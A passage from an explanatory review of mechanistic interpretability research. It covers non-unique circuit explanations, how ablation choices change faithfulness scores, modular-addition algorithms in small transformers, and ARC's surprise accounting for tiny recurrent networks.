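Smaller units are easier to describe one at a time, but a full account has to combine the descriptions. The 10,000 pieces in the model that Bushnaq and colleagues studied form about 50 million possible pairs. Most pairs probably never interact, but the account has to establish which ones do, and how. The quotation-mark circuit uses only 9 of the 41 connections that its main parts have to the rest of the model, and the other 32 may matter on other text.

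The decomposition also adds its own error. Write $h$ for a component's true output, $d$ for the decomposition's version of it and $\hat h$ for the output that the descriptions predict. Then

$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert\le\lVert h-d\rVert+\lVert d-\hat h\rVert$$

Better descriptions reduce only the second term. Parameter decomposition can make the first term zero by keeping the leftover weights, but those weights then need an explanation too.

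Defenders of smaller units can reply that a model with 144 heads always had more than 144 things to explain, and that dividing the heads only reveals them. Only about 205 pieces matter at any one position, and if the others are irrelevant in every combination, explanations of single texts should add up to an explanation of the whole model. Gao and colleagues also expect that programs could do much of the describing once the units are simpler.

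Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested this idea on the smallest possible unit, a single weight. They removed one weight from an MLP layer, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short program to identify those places. They then restored the weight only where the program said it mattered. With $L_0$ for the normal loss, $L_{\text{removed}}$ for the loss without the weight and $L_f$ for the loss after this partial restoration, the score is

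$$\text{recovery}=1-\frac{L_f-L_0}{L_{\text{removed}}-L_0}$$

A description passed if restoring the weight at the positions it covered recovered at least 75% of the effect, and restoring the weight at all other positions recovered no more than 25%. It also had to cover no more than half of all positions, which ruled out "everywhere" as a description.

| Model | Weights that passed on the original text | Weights that passed reliably on new text |
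|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Ordinary, simple stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (ordinary) | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages cover only nonzero weights. Sparse training clearly helps, and about a quarter of the sparse models' most influential weights passed reliably, but at least 85% of the nonzero weights in every model did not. The descriptions cover when a weight matters but not what it does in those cases. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim chose this kind of description as a starting point.

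Some behaviours may not divide into simple parts. Luger and colleagues suspect that the answer-selection head does one thing that needs many dimensions, because it matches many kinds of content by the same rule. Methods that break a head's output into single directions would split that rule into many features, as they already do with induction. Luger and colleagues propose a more direct test for polysemantic heads. They would replace the line-width head with three heads that each perform one of its behaviours, then check whether the three together reproduce its output.

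## Different accounts that pass the same tests

More than one explanation may pass the same test. Another set of components might reproduce the model's behaviour equally well, or the same components might fit a different algorithm. When researchers compare two candidate circuits, the score they use may favour the worse one. These are separate problems, since a network could have a single good circuit that fits several algorithms, or many circuits that all carry out the same algorithm.

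### Every explanation of a tiny network

Méloux and colleagues studied networks small enough to list every candidate circuit. Their main example, a network with two hidden layers of three neurons, computes exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran each possible subnetwork with everything else removed and found 85 that always gave the right answer.

They then asked which logic gates the neurons in each circuit could represent. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 for the inputs (0, 0), 1 for (0, 1) and (1, 0), and 2 for (1, 1). The neuron computes OR if 1 and 2 both count as "on", and AND if only 2 does. Either reading can be consistent, as long as other neurons in the circuit preserve the distinction that reading ignores. The 85 circuits had 45,543 consistent readings in total, an average of about 536 per circuit.

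Starting from an algorithm gave a similar result. The researchers took two algorithms for XOR and, for each one, looked for groups of neurons that responded to interchange interventions exactly as that algorithm's variables should. Both algorithms fitted perfectly in more than one place, and the search found 159 such mappings.

As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, which suggests that fewer rival explanations fit a network that performs more tasks. But a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

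These totals probably include many near-duplicates, because Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons. XOR also has only four inputs, apart from some added noise, so the test is easy to pass. A language model can be tested on far more inputs, but it also has far more components that could be combined into explanations.

### Two circuits that share 4% of their connections

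Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found very different circuits for the same task in GPT-2. They used gradient descent to find a circuit for the indirect-object task, then searched again with a penalty on every connection the earlier circuit had used. To compare the two sets of connections, $E_A$ and $E_B$, they divided the number that appear in both by the number that appear in either:

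$$\text{IoU}(A,B)=\frac{|E_A\cap E_B|}{|E_A\cup E_B|}=\frac{96}{2351}\approx 4.1\%$$

Circuit A has 1,158 connections and circuit B has 1,289. With all other connections set to zero, each circuit ranked the right name above the wrong one in every test sentence. On the other tasks, which mostly test grammatical agreement, pairs of circuits overlapped by 5.1% to 11.0%, and the circuits were 91% to 100% accurate.

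The researchers describe these overlaps as close to chance. Two random sets the same sizes as A and B, drawn from GPT-2's roughly 32,500 possible connections, would share about 46 connections, or 1.9%. A and B share about twice as many as chance would predict, but they are mostly different. When the researchers ran the search 20 times, only 11 connections appeared in every circuit. Without the penalty, only 20 did, so the penalty isn't the main source of the variety.

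It is less clear that the intact model uses both circuits. Removing either one lowered accuracy to about 46%, close to guessing, even though more than nine tenths of the other remained. If the two were independent mechanisms, either would still work after the other was removed. Each circuit can do the task with the rest of the model switched off, but that doesn't show that it does so when the whole model is running.

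The smallest circuit they found is another example. It has three connections: from the input to the first MLP layer, from there to the value input of head 10.7, and from that head to the output. Alone, it scores the right name above the wrong one in 86.7% of sentences. This is surprising, because head 10.7 suppresses the right name in the intact model. A likely explanation is that the head's queries and keys receive no input in this circuit, so it attends evenly to the whole sentence. It would then suppress every name, but "John" more than "Mary", because "John" appears twice and "Mary" once.

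Chen and colleagues conclude that the circuits researchers find are meaningful and causally relevant, but that nobody should call one of them *the* mechanism for a task. They also prove, under simplifying assumptions, that alternative circuits must exist. If each connection adds a roughly fixed amount to the output, some very different subsets of connections must add up to nearly the same total, because the number of possible subsets grows so quickly with the size of the model. A small difference between totals doesn't change the answer if the right name scores well above the others.

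This argument depends on testing only the circuits' answers. A stricter requirement left less room for alternatives. When the researchers used another discovery method and required circuits to match the model's whole probability distribution, the least similar pair overlapped by 34%, compared with 6.4% when the circuits only had to pick the right name.

Groups of neurons can be interchangeable too. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) tested a model on two-step questions, such as one that goes from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and then to the villain, Scar. Yavuz took the values of 12 MLP neurons from the model's run on a question whose answer is "Simba" and copied them into its run on the two-step question. This usually made the model prefer "Simba" to "Scar". Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons.

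For many questions, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer. Among questions where the full group worked, this happened for 3 of 10 in Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 in Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 in Gemma-3-1B. It was more common when the model was less confident (13 of 15 cases, against 4 of 13), although Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the results. One would expect this pattern if a small lead is easy to overturn in several ways.

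### Whether different circuits compute different things

Circuits with different connections may carry out the same computation. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* with a copying task. A model sees a sequence of random words, then the start of the same sequence again, and has to predict the word that came next. They built versions of the task from words of different frequencies and extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models.

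Circuits for different frequencies shared between 37% and 76% of their connections on average, depending on the model. Connections that appeared only in circuits for one frequency, such as rare words, were not specialised for it. When the researchers added them to the connections that all the circuits shared, accuracy on other frequencies improved 81% to 97% as much as accuracy on their own. In every model except the smallest, the connections that most frequencies had in common recovered at least 99% of the circuits' accuracy.

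A test that finds no difference might be too weak to detect one. To check for this, the researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue: copy from the prompt or recall a memorised answer. Their tests detected that the two rules used different mechanisms.

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. Mahale varied seven choices that researchers make when looking for a circuit, such as the discovery method, the form of ablation and the score, and obtained 7,561 results. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their connections. In about 48% of the results, the behaviour was located mainly in early layers, and in 44% it was located mainly in late ones.

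The circuits also agreed barely more than chance on which sentences they got right, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.015 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). If they had all been versions of one mechanism, they should have failed on similar sentences.

Part of this disagreement comes from differences in circuit size. The circuits range from 10 to 10,000 connections, and a circuit of 10 that lay entirely inside one of 10,000 would have an overlap of 0.1%. About a third of the circuits had only 10 connections, and circuits of the least accurate sizes were right barely more than half the time. But kappa stayed below 0.05 even among larger, accurate circuits. Mahale also compared circuits of equal size by only the part of the model they pointed to, and 27% of pairs still pointed to different parts.

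The two studies set different standards for a circuit. Makou and colleagues used one discovery method with one form of ablation, and nearly all of the circuits they compared kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy. Mahale deliberately included circuits from every combination of settings that a published implementation offers. Different circuits are more likely to reflect one mechanism if each reproduces most of the behaviour under the same test, but neither study covers enough tasks to show that this holds generally.

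### Comparing two models without writing down the algorithm

If several algorithms fit one circuit, comparing just one of them with another model's algorithm can be misleading. Sun and Toneva propose asking whether two models share an interpretation without first specifying that interpretation. They call two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

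No one can list all those networks, so their method generates a sample:

1. Take two models, A and B, and find the components each uses for the task.
2. Alter components of A that don't matter for the task. The variant should still use A's algorithm, whatever that is.
3. Measure how well a linear transformation can turn one network's internal vectors into another's, and use this to check whether A is closer to its own variant than to B.
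4. Do the same for B, and repeat the whole process $n$ times.

If the two models share an interpretation, a model's own variant should be the closer one only about half the time. With $s$ for the number of times it was closer, out of $2n$ comparisons, the score is

$$\text{congruity}=1-\left|\frac{s}{n}-1\right|$$

If the variant always wins, then $s=2n$ and the score is 0. If it wins half the time, the score is 1.

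Sun and Toneva tested this on transformers they had built to use six known algorithms for checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10. Four of the algorithms sort the list, and two look for duplicates by counting. Networks with the same algorithm scored high. Scores averaged 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between sorting and counting, so the measure also reflects partial similarity.

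On the indirect-object task, the average was 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia models, and 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. This agrees with earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families. If the method is reliable, researchers could explain a small model and apply the explanation to a larger one that scores as equivalent.

Researchers using the method still have to find a circuit, since they need to know which components are safe to alter. The variants of a real model also keep most of its weights, so they may resemble it for reasons unrelated to the algorithm. And two networks could follow the same steps but encode the intermediate results so differently that no linear transformation connects them. A high score is therefore easier to interpret than a low one, but neither identifies the algorithm.

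### How the choice of ablation changes a circuit's score

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, gave an early warning about the scores themselves. They listed six choices behind any ablation test:

- how finely the researcher divides the model
- whether to ablate whole components, single connections or entire paths
- what value to substitute
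- which token positions to include
- whether to destroy a clean signal or restore it to a corrupted run
- whether to change the circuit or everything outside it

They compared seven earlier studies, and no two had made the same choices.

The indirect-object circuit's 87% faithfulness depends on such choices. Wang and colleagues described particular connections between heads, but tested the circuit by ablating whole heads outside it, which left intact many connections they had not described. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead of whole heads, the circuit recovered almost 150% of the model's logit difference on average. The circuit as described was therefore less faithful than the one Wang and colleagues had tested.

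The score also depends on how one averages across sentences. Suppose the model's logit differences on two sentences are 1 and 5, while the circuit gives 3 on both. Averaging the logit differences before comparing them gives the circuit a score of 100%. Scoring each sentence first gives 300% and 60%, which average to 180%. Miller and colleagues found that recovery varied widely between sentences, exceeding 10,000% on some.

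Makou and colleagues found an even larger effect when they ablated whole components instead of connections. Accuracy rose by up to 85 percentage points when they kept every outgoing connection of each component in a circuit, not just the ones the discovery method selected.

Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. With mean ablation, the circuit only has to choose between the names, but with zero ablation it also has to predict that a name should come next. Two different scores may therefore both be right because they measure different tasks.

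In one of Yavuz's experiments, two ways of ablating the same neurons gave very different results. Qwen3-0.6B chose between two cities in questions about capitals. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the right answer's lead by 27%, while doing the same to random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' values with those from other capital questions also had almost no effect, because the values hardly varied between questions. The model depends on these neurons' output, but there is no evidence that the output carries information about any particular capital. A researcher who had used only zero ablation might have concluded that these neurons stored the answer.

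*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) argues more generally that a circuit depends on the discovery procedure as well as the model, and that researchers seldom report how stable their circuits are. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, partly addresses this by reporting a circuit's score under several forms of ablation and measuring whether discovery gives the same circuit on different samples of data.

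### When the score prefers the worse circuit

Even with a fixed test, the circuit with the higher score may not be the better one. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied how often this happens, comparing circuits of equal size because a larger circuit would have an advantage.

Each circuit got two scores. Faithfulness, $F$, is the negative KL divergence between the model's predictions and the circuit's, averaged over 100 sentences. Held-out behaviour, $Q$, is usually the share of 100 other sentences on which the circuit gives the same answer as the intact model, even if that answer is wrong. The researchers always calculated $Q$ with resample ablation. If $B$ is the better circuit by this standard and $W$ the worse, faithfulness misranks the pair when

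$$Q(B)>Q(W)\quad\text{but}\quad F(W)>F(B)$$

They applied this to circuits from four discovery methods on four tasks, including the indirect-object task. EAP is edge attribution patching, EAP-IG refines it with more accurate gradient estimates, and Edge-SP uses gradient descent to learn which connections to keep. The first three columns of figures show the share of pairs that faithfulness misranked under each form of ablation. The last column shows the average difference in $Q$ among the pairs misranked under resampling.

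| Method | Resampling | Mean | Zero | Average loss, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% | 1.82 |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% | 1.10 |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% | 0.87 |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% | 1.96 |

The discovery methods are only part of the cause. Geng and colleagues also made circuits by randomly swapping components in and out of published ones, and faithfulness misranked 4.4% to 7.8% of the resulting pairs under resampling. Under zero ablation, it misranked 53.4% of the pairs for a year-completion task, and the circuits it wrongly ranked higher were 25.5 points worse on average.

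Their explanation is context distortion. Ablating everything outside a circuit also changes some of the inputs to the components inside it. Suppose a neuron outputs $\text{ReLU}(x+c)$, where $x$ is −1 or 1 and comes from inside the circuit, and $c$ comes from outside. In the intact model $c$ is 1, so the neuron outputs 0 when $x$ is −1 and 2 when $x$ is 1. If the ablation changes $c$ to −1, the neuron outputs 0 in both cases, so its output no longer depends on $x$ even though its weights are the same. A rival circuit with a cruder component that doesn't depend on $c$ might then get a higher score.

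Attention heads are similarly sensitive. An ablation that raises an irrelevant position's attention score reduces attention to the relevant one, even if the signal at that relevant position is intact.

To test this explanation, Geng and colleagues selected 100 misranked pairs with a difference in $Q$ of at least half a point. They restored the intact model's signals on some connections outside the circuits and recalculated faithfulness. For 96 of the 100 pairs, they found a set of connections that reversed the ranking, both on the sentences they had used for the search and on new ones. They had divided the connections into groups, and in 60 cases restoring about 5% of the groups was enough.

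However, the search tried up to 50 sets of connections for each pair and needed only one to succeed, and a search like that might also overturn some correct rankings. The researchers acknowledge that the restored signals may give a circuit information it couldn't have computed itself. The experiment is good evidence that faithfulness rankings depend on signals outside the circuit, but weaker evidence that restoring those signals makes a ranking more accurate.

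The standard for "better" is also open to question, because $Q$ measures agreement under one form of ablation. A circuit with a high $Q$ has matched the model's answers while receiving distorted signals, and Geng and colleagues accept that it could do this without using the model's real mechanism. In the resampling column, both scores come from the same kind of ablation, so they must disagree partly because $F$ compares probabilities while $Q$ compares answers, and partly because the sentences differ. The average losses in that column are one or two sentences in 100, so many of these pairs were nearly tied.

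The higher error rates under mean and zero ablation are stronger evidence that the choice of ablation matters, but they don't establish that resampling is the best choice, since resampling had the advantage of matching the standard.

### Whether there has to be one right account

The lack of a unique explanation may not always matter. Méloux and colleagues point out that someone who wants to predict or control a model could accept any explanation that lets them do so. Physicists can describe the same motion with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which use different underlying quantities but give identical predictions.

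The comparison works only if the rival accounts make the same predictions. Two circuits that agree on the test sentences may differ on other sentences or after someone edits the model. The three-connection circuit predicts most answers on the indirect-object task, but it would lead someone to expect the model to do worse without head 10.7, even though that head normally makes the right name less likely.

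Other rivals may be the same account at different levels of detail. For example, "Choose the name that appears only once" is compatible with the three-step procedure of finding, discarding and copying names. Sun and Toneva hold that any interpretation depends on a chosen level of abstraction. At the coarsest level, based only on inputs and outputs, all networks that give the same answers share an interpretation, while at the finest level a network shares its interpretation only with exact copies of itself. Asking whether an account is unique makes little sense without fixing a level in between. But distinguishing levels doesn't resolve the XOR example, where OR and AND are rival descriptions of one neuron at the same level.

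Stricter tests can rule out some of the remaining accounts. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) checks whether a circuit reproduces the model's mistakes. Many mechanisms can give the right answer, but fewer will also go wrong on the same sentences as the model. The indirect-object circuit matched 14.2% of the model's errors. Adding 63 combinations of heads and token positions raised this to 75.1%, which means that much of what the original circuit lacked was in components that earlier tests had not required.

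Méloux and colleagues found that more than one explanation remained even when they chose the sparsest circuit, and they doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject an account. They suggest requiring an explanation to account for all of a network's internal states and to give a causal reason for anything it omits. This requirement would still need limits on how researchers may translate activations into variables, because Sutter and colleagues proved that unrestricted translations can match almost any network to any algorithm.

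Requiring descriptions to predict a component's actual output would rule out more of them. The neuron in the XOR example outputs 0, 1 or 2. OR and AND each have only two values, so neither can predict all three outputs, but "the number of inputs that are 1" predicts them exactly.

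## Near-complete accounts of very small networks

Explanations have come closest to complete for very small networks, because researchers can check a description against the network's output on every possible input. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) did this in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* for a transformer that adds whole numbers modulo 113. Modular addition wraps around like the hours on a clock, where three hours after 11 is 2.

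The network has one layer, with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons. It takes two numbers from 0 to 112, so it has only 12,769 (113²) possible inputs. The researchers trained it on 30% of them. It memorised those first, and its accuracy on the rest jumped only much later, a pattern known as grokking.

### Addition by rotation

The network adds numbers by adding angles:

1. The embedding turns each number $a$ into a point on a circle, $(\cos wa, \sin wa)$, where $w=2\pi k/113$ for some whole number $k$.
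2. The attention heads and the MLP combine the two points using the identity $\cos w(a+b)=\cos wa\cos wb-\sin wa\sin wb$ and the matching one for the sine.
3. For each possible answer $c$, the output weights calculate $\cos w(a+b-c)$, which reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is correct.

With a single value of $k$, the closest wrong answer would score $\cos(2\pi/113)\approx 0.998$, almost as high as the right one. The network adds up the scores for five values of $k$ (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). This widens the gap, because the five waves peak together only at the right answer.

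A weighted sum of these five cosines accounts for 95% of the variance in all 1.4 million logits (113 for each input). When Nanda and colleagues replaced the real logits with this sum, the network's loss fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, so the part the sum omits slightly hurt performance. The output weights use almost only ten directions in the MLP's activations, a sine and a cosine for each $k$. Removing those directions raised the loss to 5.27, worse than random guessing (4.73).

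The researchers also found that for 433 of the 512 neurons, a quadratic formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency accounts for more than 85% of the variance in the neuron's output. Replacing all 433 neurons with their formulas at once raised the loss by only 3% and left the accuracy unchanged. Few descriptions of language-model components both predict numerical outputs over a whole input range and pass a replacement test like this.

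The quadratic formulas fit the other 79 neurons less well. More importantly, the researchers fitted the formulas to the neurons' outputs, which does not explain how a ReLU neuron, which adds up its inputs and sets negative totals to zero, could multiply $\cos wa$ by $\cos wb$. Attention can multiply because it scales the vectors it copies by weights that also depend on the input. Two of the four heads do approximately compute such products, but the MLP's contribution needed a separate explanation.

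### Clock and pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, supplied part of that explanation by studying networks that add modulo 59. They used the name "clock" for the algorithm described above. They then trained a transformer with constant attention, so it could not use attention to multiply. It still arranged the numbers in circles but used a different algorithm, which they called the "pizza".

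The pizza algorithm averages the two points. The midpoint is

$$\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\left(\cos\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

On a clock face, the pairs 1 and 3, 12 and 4, and 6 and 10 all add up to 4. The midpoints of the first two pairs lie in the direction of 2, and the midpoint of the third lies in the opposite direction, towards 8, so all three are on one line through the centre. The network therefore only has to determine which line the midpoint is closest to. The points closest to each line form two opposite slices of the pizza.

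A ReLU layer can do this without multiplying its inputs. Two ReLU neurons together give an absolute value, since $|z|=\text{ReLU}(z)+\text{ReLU}(-z)$. Suppose such a pair measures the midpoint along a direction at angle $\varphi$. Writing $s$ for $w(a+b)$, the part of its output that depends on the sum is

$$\left|\cos\left(\tfrac{s}{2}-\varphi\right)\right|=\frac{2}{\pi}+\frac{4}{3\pi}\cos(s-2\varphi)-\frac{4}{15\pi}\cos(2s-4\varphi)+\dots$$

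The absolute value has turned the half-angle $s/2$ into the full angle $s$ that the answer requires. If many pairs have evenly spread directions and suitable output weights, the unwanted terms cancel, and the logit for $c$ is proportional to

$$\left|\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos w(a+b-c)$$

Zhong and colleagues give this formula for the pizza algorithm. The cancellation is exact only in the ideal case, so a real network with a limited number of neurons will have some error left over.

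The clock's formula lacks the first factor, so the two algorithms make different predictions. When the researchers kept only one circle of the constant-attention network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in its logits. The clock formula explained about 75%, so a wrong algorithm can still account for much of the variation in a network's output.

The first factor also predicts where the network will fail. On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, though the two pairs have different sums. With one circle, the constant-attention network was right on 32.8% of inputs, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular differences between the two numbers. With three circles, whose weak points differ, it reached 91.4%. A standard transformer that used the clock method reached 100% with three circles.

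Changing a network's width or the strength of its attention could switch it from one algorithm to the other. Some networks ran several imperfect versions of the pizza algorithm in parallel, and others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves. An explanation of one network may therefore be wrong for another with nearly the same design and training data. The number of frequencies also varies. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), earlier work found that the number was about half the modulus in one-layer MLPs but far smaller in one-layer transformers.

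Multiplication seemed harder to explain, because networks trained on it appeared to use a dense mixture of all frequencies. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces this to the choice of coordinates. For a prime modulus, every nonzero number is a power of one fixed number, so multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. Analysed in terms of these exponents, the network used only a few frequencies, and its algorithm was again addition on a circle. A network can therefore look complicated simply because researchers have not found the right way to describe it.

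### How understanding shortens a proof

The evidence for these algorithms is mostly good fits and successful replacements. Gross and colleagues sought stronger evidence. Their proofs, described earlier, guarantee a minimum accuracy for transformers that find the largest of four numbers.

In these networks, the attention head takes a weighted average of what it reads from the four positions. Once the largest number and the final number are fixed, each remaining number makes its own separate contribution for or against the right answer. An input in which the two remaining numbers differ is therefore never harder than one in which the worse of them appears twice. Only inputs with at most three different numbers need to be checked, which reduces the number of cases from roughly 64⁴ to roughly 64³.

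Shorter proofs have to avoid trying every combination of three numbers, which requires knowing what the weight matrices contain. For example, suppose a score is the sum of $f=y$ and $g=(10-y)+z$, where $y$ is 0 or 10 and $z$ is −1 or 1. The true minimum is 9. Minimising $f$ and $g$ separately gives a bound of 0 + (−1) = −1, because the two minima use different values of $y$. A proof that uses the fact that $g$ depends mainly on $y$ can move $g$'s average over $z$, which is $10-y$, into $f$. The first part is then always 10 and the remainder, $z$, is at least −1, so the bound is 9.

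Gross and colleagues used this trick because they had found, by studying the network, which parts barely varied with which numbers. It raised the accuracy they could prove from 34.9% to 70.2%, with a proof of about the same length.

They also measured how much each proof left unexplained by counting the free parameters needed to describe the network if the proof's assumptions held. Running every input leaves about 2³⁰ free parameters, the proof based on three different numbers leaves about 2¹⁴, and the shorter proofs leave between 2¹² and 2¹³. Among proofs of similar length, the bounds were tighter for networks that fitted the description better, though the correlation was only moderate.

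### Estimates instead of proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that supported this work, considers proof too strict a standard for large networks, because a proof must assume that small errors combine in the worst way. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) proposes assuming that the unexplained parts have no special structure until someone finds some. Mathematicians reason this way about the digits of π. Nobody has proved that a tenth of them are zeros, but one tenth is the sensible estimate because the digits have no known pattern.

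ARC applied this approach to the network that finds the largest of four numbers, and its estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds were. But an estimate can be wrong if the network contains structure that nobody has noticed.

ARC's *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, calls an estimate of a network's accuracy "mechanistic" if it is deduced from the network's weights rather than generalised from a sample of its answers. One ARC researcher admits that the organisation has no clear definition of the term. Its working rule is never to assume that the network, or any part of it, behaves similarly on seen and unseen inputs.

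Mechanistic estimates vary in quality. If a network chooses among ten positions, "10% accurate" is a mechanistic estimate, but a very poor one. ARC judges an estimate partly by whether it is as accurate as random sampling that uses the same amount of computation. Its other measure is surprise accounting, which counts how much coincidence remains once one has the explanation:

$$\text{total surprise}=\text{surprise of the explanation}+\text{surprise given the explanation}$$

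ARC illustrates this with a random-looking circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that has eight inputs and outputs TRUE for all 256 input combinations. Without an explanation, each output is treated as a fair coin toss, so the 256 TRUEs carry 256 bits of surprise. Specifying that the last gate is an OR takes one bit. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three quarters of the time, so each case now carries $\log_2(4/3)\approx 0.415$ bits of surprise.

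| What the explanation points out | Bits in the explanation | Bits left over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, every AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The last explanation shows that one half of the circuit is the exact negation of the other, and "X or not X" is always true. The circuit's designer had chosen one half at random and built the other as its negation, so there was no reason to expect an explanation that took less work.

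ARC uses the same comparison to define full understanding of a trained network. An account is full if its total surprise is no more than the bits of optimisation that selected the network. Roughly, if only one random set of weights in 2⁴⁰ would perform as well, training has applied 40 bits of optimisation. An explanation with more surprise than this probably treats something that has a common cause as a coincidence.

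### A network with ten parameters

ARC's collection contains networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. Its most thoroughly studied family finds the position of the second-largest number in a list. These are recurrent networks, which read one number $x_t$ at a time and update a short list of neuron values $h$, starting from zero:

$$h_{t+1}=\text{ReLU}(W^{hh}h_t+W^{hi}x_t),\qquad \text{logits}=W^{oh}h_n$$

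The smallest network that ARC works through has two neurons and reads two numbers, $x_0$ and $x_1$, so the second-largest is just the smaller one. It has 2 + 4 + 4 = 10 parameters. After a rescaling that does not affect the outputs, its weights have the form

$$W^{hi}=\begin{pmatrix}+1\\-1\end{pmatrix},\quad W^{hh}=\begin{pmatrix}-p&q\\r&-s\end{pmatrix},\quad W^{oh}=\begin{pmatrix}+&-\\-&+\end{pmatrix}$$

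where $p$ and $s$ are positive and at most 1, $q$ and $r$ are at least 1, and only the signs of $W^{oh}$ are shown.

If every weight were exactly 1 or −1, the network would never make a mistake. Given the numbers 3 and 5, its neurons hold (3, 0) after the first number and (5 − 3, 0) = (2, 0) after the second. The logits are then 2 and −2, so the network correctly picks the first position.

The trained weights only approximate this. To find out how often the network fails, ARC studied the logit of the second position minus that of the first, which should be positive when $x_0$ is larger. Because the network uses only ReLUs and has no constant terms, the plane of possible inputs divides into wedges that meet at the origin. Within each wedge the difference is linear:

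$$\Delta=a_0x_0-a_1x_1,\qquad a_0,a_1>0$$

There are six wedges. In four of them, only one neuron is active at the end, and the sign of $\Delta$ is always correct. For example, if $x_0$ is positive and $x_1$ is less than $p\,x_0$, then $\Delta$ is a positive multiple of $r x_0-x_1$. Since $r$ is at least 1, $\Delta$ is positive, which is the correct sign.

The line $x_0=x_1$ runs through the other two wedges. Both neurons are active there, and $\Delta$ has the right sign everywhere only if $a_0$ and $a_1$ are equal. In the trained network, they are equal to within about one part in 2¹¹, or 2,048. The line where the network changes its answer is therefore tilted away from $x_0=x_1$ by about 1/4,096 of a radian in each wedge. The two slivers in which it answers wrongly have a combined angle of about 1/2,048 of a radian. ARC draws the inputs from a standard Gaussian distribution, which makes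 every direction equally likely, so the error rate is

$$\frac{1}{2\pi\times 2^{11}}\approx\frac{1}{13{,}000}$$

This is very close to the measured rate. The calculation takes a few operations, whereas sampling would need tens of thousands of inputs to reach the same precision.

ARC then counted the surprise in the explanation:

- The signs of the ten weights, and whether each of the four entries of $W^{hh}$ is larger or smaller than 1 in size, cost 14 bits.
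- Which of $a_0$ and $a_1$ is larger in each of the four outer wedges costs 4 bits.
- The near-equality of $a_0$ and $a_1$ in the other two wedges costs 11 bits each, or 22 bits.

The total is 40 bits, with almost no surprise left over. It could arguably be 36, because the ratio of $a_0$ to $a_1$ in each outer wedge is the size of one entry of $W^{hh}$, which the first step already checked.

The amount of optimisation is less certain. ARC says only that 40 bits "plausibly matches" it, because training probably had to make the two coefficients nearly equal. The total size of the weights gives a loose upper limit, which is 320 bits for ten weights if each takes 32 bits.

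### From 32 parameters to 432

The next network ARC studied has four neurons and 32 parameters, takes three numbers as input, and is 98.5% accurate. Checking every region separately would already take too much computation to count as a good explanation, so the researchers used approximate symmetries to treat similar regions together. Their estimates were about as efficient as sampling. They believe they "more-or-less" understand the network fully, but they are less sure of this than they are for the smaller one.

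They were not able to do the same for a network with 16 neurons that reads ten numbers. It has 432 parameters and is 95.3% accurate. Five of its neurons have clear formulas, and the simplest two, neurons 2 and 4, track the largest number so far. If their values are $u$ and $v$, the next number $x$ changes them to approximately

$$u'=u+v,\qquad v'=\text{ReLU}(x-u-v)$$

Given the numbers 3, 5 and 4, the values of neurons 2 and 4 go from (0, 0) to (0, 3), then (3, 2), then (5, 0). Neuron 2 holds the maximum from one step earlier, and neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest number raised it. Their sum is the current maximum, or zero if every number so far has been negative.

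Neurons 7, 6 and 1 build on this pair. Neuron 7 holds the current maximum minus the latest number. Neuron 6 calculates the same difference but leaves the number before the latest one out of the maximum, and neuron 1 leaves out the number before that. These leave-one-out maxima are useful for the task because if leaving out a number lowers the maximum, that number was the largest, and the new maximum is the second-largest.

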